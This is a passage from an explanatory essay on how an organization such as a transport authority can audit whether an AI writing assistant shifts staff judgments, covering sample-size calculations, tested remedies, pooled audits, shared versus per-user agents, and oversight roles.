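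The people who score the documents shouldn't know which ones were written with AI assistance. In a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), two doctors scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing how its author had worked, and reconciled scores more than two points apart. Scorers may still recognize AI prose, so the authority should ask them to guess which documents were assisted. If they guess better than chance, the scoring isn't really blind.

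A second AI model is a risky replacement for the human scorers because it may share the assistant's lean. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an AI auditor from a different model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the model it checked.

The authority should compare the groups as it originally assigned them, even if some people broke the rules. Everett's team kept six doctors in their assigned group although they hadn't always followed the instructions. Dropping such people or moving them to the other group could distort the result, because people who follow rules may differ in other ways from those who don't.

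Finally, the authority should repeat the audit after each model update, because a new version may lean differently.

### How many documents, and how many writers?

The earlier estimate of 1,570 documents per group, for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, assumed that the documents were independent. Reports by the same writer usually aren't, because some writers are stricter than others. If some writers get the assistant and others don't, the authority has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

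1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of reports per writer, and r is the correlation between reports by the same writer. With 50 reports per writer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group then needs about 9,250 reports from 185 writers.

The authority's 10,000 reports a year come from only 200 writers at 50 reports each, or 100 writers per group. Collecting more reports from these writers won't solve the problem, because each group would need at least 157 writers (1,570 × 0.1) even with unlimited reports per writer.

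Randomizing reports is better, so that everybody writes half of them with the assistant and half without. A strict writer then affects both groups equally. The required sample falls to about 1,410 reports per group, which 57 writers could supply in a year. The authority could have staff write only a tenth of their reports without the assistant if it compared about 7,800 reports in total.

However, writers may carry the assistant's habits into their unassisted reports. If half the shift carries over, the audit will find a shift of 0.05 instead of 0.1 and need about 5,600 reports per group, which is four times as many but still fewer than 9,250.

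The table shows the smallest shift, in standard deviations, that different organizations would have an 80% chance of detecting in a year. It assumes 50 reports per writer, equal groups and no carryover.

| Organization | Randomizing writers | Randomizing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 writers | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 40 writers | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Four offices of 40 writers, pooled | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 200 writers | 0.14 | 0.05 |

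### What smaller organizations can do

An office with ten writers probably can't detect a shift of 0.1, but it also has less at stake. If it handles 500 cases a year and half of them pass a cutoff, a shift of that size changes about 20 decisions a year.

An easier test uses old cases that staff decided before they had AI. The office has the assistant draft new reports on these cases and compares their scores with those of the originals. Because both scores come from the same case, differences between cases cancel out. If the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, about 200 cases are enough to detect an average shift of 0.2, provided the original reports come from many writers. The office can rerun the same cases after every model update. It can also check for favoritism by swapping two suppliers' names in the same file and seeing whether the score changes. These tests measure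 only the assistant's drafts, though, and a person may correct some of the shift before approving them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tested versions of four remedies: having people record their own judgment before consulting the assistant, limiting what the assistant does, using different models, and requiring an argument for the opposing view. The experiments were short, and none followed an organization's documents over time.

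An organization can ask people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In Everett's trial, 70 US doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82% on average, and those who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answers first did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored close to 90%, compared with 75% for doctors without it. When the AI is that much better, people who stick to their own answers also keep their mistakes. But average scores don't show whether the doctors' remaining errors became more alike, which is the risk that recording judgments first is supposed to reduce.

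Requiring people to think before they use AI may lead to worse work if managers don't allow enough time for it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. People who worked without AI at first wrote better essays than those who had it from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had only 10.

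Recording analysts' judgments before they see the assistant's advice also lets an organization measure its influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* compared pathologists' estimates before and after they saw AI advice, and found that the estimates moved about halfway toward the AI's on average. They seemed to move further under time pressure. If an analyst first scores a supplier 6, sees the assistant's score of 4 and settles on 5, the authority can record a change of −1. The average of these changes would show whether the assistant tends to raise or lower scores, but it would miss any habits that analysts had already picked up from it.

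A person's first judgment should stay out of the assistant's prompt until the assistant has finished its draft. Transcripts from Everett's trial suggested that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis when the AI received them with the case.

**Limiting the assistant to search or editing.** Another group in Benk and Miller's experiment used AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Their standard of evidence didn't differ significantly from that of people without AI, but the result is too imprecise to rule out a shift as large as the one caused by recommendations. They also took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. When an explanation was added to the recommendation, the measured shift was larger than with the recommendation alone.

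In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who chose to use AI lightly also wrote much like the control group. Restricting AI to editing is probably safer than letting it write the draft, though even grammar edits can change an argument.

Who writes the final text also seems to affect how varied the work is. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), people wrote short stories or suggested hypotheses, such as why stars might be disappearing one by one. When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories slightly less varied. Reversing the roles, so that people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text, made both less varied. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that AI broadened people's ideas when it asked questions,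 but when it made suggestions, it narrowed them in one experiment and not in another.

**Varying the models.** Nguyen's team also replaced the single model with a mix of five models and many personas (instructions to write as a particular kind of person). The texts were more varied in most settings, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

A high variety score doesn't rule out a lean. Suppose a share x of people use the assistant. The average difference between two randomly chosen texts is then

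(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

where H is the average difference between two unassisted texts, A between two assisted texts, and B between one of each. If H is 0.6, A is 0.5 and B is 0.7, variety rises from 0.6 when nobody uses the assistant to 0.625 when half do, then falls to 0.5 when everybody does. The increase at half adoption comes from the gap between assisted and unassisted texts, which may be the shift that the audit is looking for.

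Different models are also only partly independent of one another. In forecasting tests, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those rates, ten runs of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models are worth about 2.2. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining a model from a different random starting point produced a second judge worth only 0.11 of an independent one. An organization should therefore choose models by testing how differently they err on its own cases, not by which company makes them.

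An organization could require each memo to include the best argument against its recommendation. The closest evidence comes from research on devil's advocates, which *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarizes. Assigning someone to challenge the prevailing view can improve a group's decisions, but people often argue superficially for views they don't hold. An AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under the right conditions, though this research has mostly used tasks with verifiable answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people advised by three AI advisers felt less pressure to conform when one adviser disagreed with the other two, but they didn't necessarily decide more accurately.

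This remedy costs little if the assistant writes the contrary case, but the assistant may then choose a weak one.

Asking people to justify their decisions has better experimental support. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for revising a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41%. They accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the first group (86% against 81%), although many of their reasons were superficial. The flawed suggestions also contained actual errors, such as an invented theory, whereas a slightly lenient risk score may contain none.

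### Pooling audits

Organizations that are too small to detect a shift alone could combine their results. Each would run the same audit and share only its estimate and standard error, so no documents would have to leave the organization. As the table shows, four offices of 40 writers each could together detect a shift half as large as the smallest one a single office could detect.

This is only a proposal. The nearest support is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on AI agents that interact across organizations. It argues that some failures are beyond any single organization's controls and require shared rules and infrastructure. Pooling works only if the organizations use similar assistants for similar work. If the assistant makes one office stricter and another more lenient, the average shift may be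 zero even though both have a problem.

### One shared agent or one for each user?

Variety can also have drawbacks. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (*Worse Together*, 2026) studied AI agents, which take actions such as booking appointments, in 77 simulated scenarios. Several users' requests competed for something limited, and either one agent served everyone or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often urgent patients got an appointment in time and the patients they displaced got a new one.

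| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One per user, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of 4 or 8 (team lead told to rank jobs by value) |
| Software release slots | 92% | 81% | 97% (team lead and a shared order of priority) |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% (clearer booking instructions) |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents sometimes placed an order before reading one another's messages. In larger groups sharing a computing budget, many agents never acted.

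These results don't show that an organization should give all its analysts the same assistant. The agents failed mainly at coordinating, and the experiment didn't test whether shared errors distorted their judgments. Each team also ran on a single model, so the study provides little evidence about mixing models.

Variety can even help agents share resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two options. To finish all eight jobs, a group needed at least six requests for the first option and two for the second. Researchers gave the agents in each group either the same random number or different ones. In one set of results, different numbers hardly changed the total requests for the first option (158 against 160 out of 216), but they divided the agents between the options well enough for nine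 of the 24 groups to finish every job.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) argues that groups need to keep independently produced ideas from converging too early. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) adds that too much diversity creates friction, so groups should aim for the right amount. For the transport authority, this suggests having analysts score suppliers separately but using one shared agent to schedule the repair bays.

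### Who watches the patterns?

Someone has to be responsible for looking at the totals. Gaube and colleagues show how their three layers of oversight could work for an AI that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio or an unfamiliar accent can cause transcription errors that lower an applicant's score.

In the real-time layer, a hiring manager sees a warning about transcription errors and can ignore the score for that applicant. In the systemic layer, a technician watches whether scores shift for particular groups of applicants and can stop the system. In the compliance layer, officers decide whether a reported pattern is unfair. People in each layer report problems to the other layers, so a manager who notices several odd scores can prompt a wider check.

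At the transport authority, supervisors would keep checking memos, an analyst outside their teams would run the audit, and a compliance officer could suspend the assistant. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four kinds of work and found it useful for clarifying who does what. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They didn't test whether the scheme reduces harm. An organization that monitors totals also needs a comparison group, because average scores can change when the applicants do.

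### Privacy, hidden AI use and the right balance

An audit could become a way to monitor employees, since it requires records of who wrote what and whether they used the assistant. The authority can replace names with codes, publish only group results, and agree in advance not to use the data in performance reviews. It still needs the codes to calculate the design effect. In an office of ten, codes won't do much to hide people's identities, so testing the assistant on old cases is better. Employees who feel watched may also hide their AI use, which would make the comparison unreliable.

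Hidden AI use is already common, as the ICML survey showed. If staff use AI on 90% of reports in the assisted group and 30% in the comparison group, a true shift of 0.1 will appear as 0.06, and the audit will need 2.8 times as many reports. Sorting reports with an AI detector instead would bring back selection bias, because people choose when to use AI. Reports from before ChatGPT are free of AI, but rules and cases may have changed since then, as they did in US medical billing.

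Even a perfect audit can only measure how much assisted and unassisted reports differ, not which are more accurate. If 54% of taxi applicants pass with assisted reports and 50% without, either group of reports could be closer to the right standard. The authority could check whether drivers who barely passed with assisted reports later receive more complaints than those who barely passed without them. It can't observe how the applicants it refused would have driven, so it also has to decide how many bad drivers it would accept to avoid refusing a good one. Managers should make that policy choice openly instead of leaving it to the assistant or treating the old pass rate as correct.

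The authority should also decide in advance how large a shift would make it act, and report the uncertainty with the result. If an audit finds no significant shift but its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.3, the assistant could still be changing hundreds of decisions a year.
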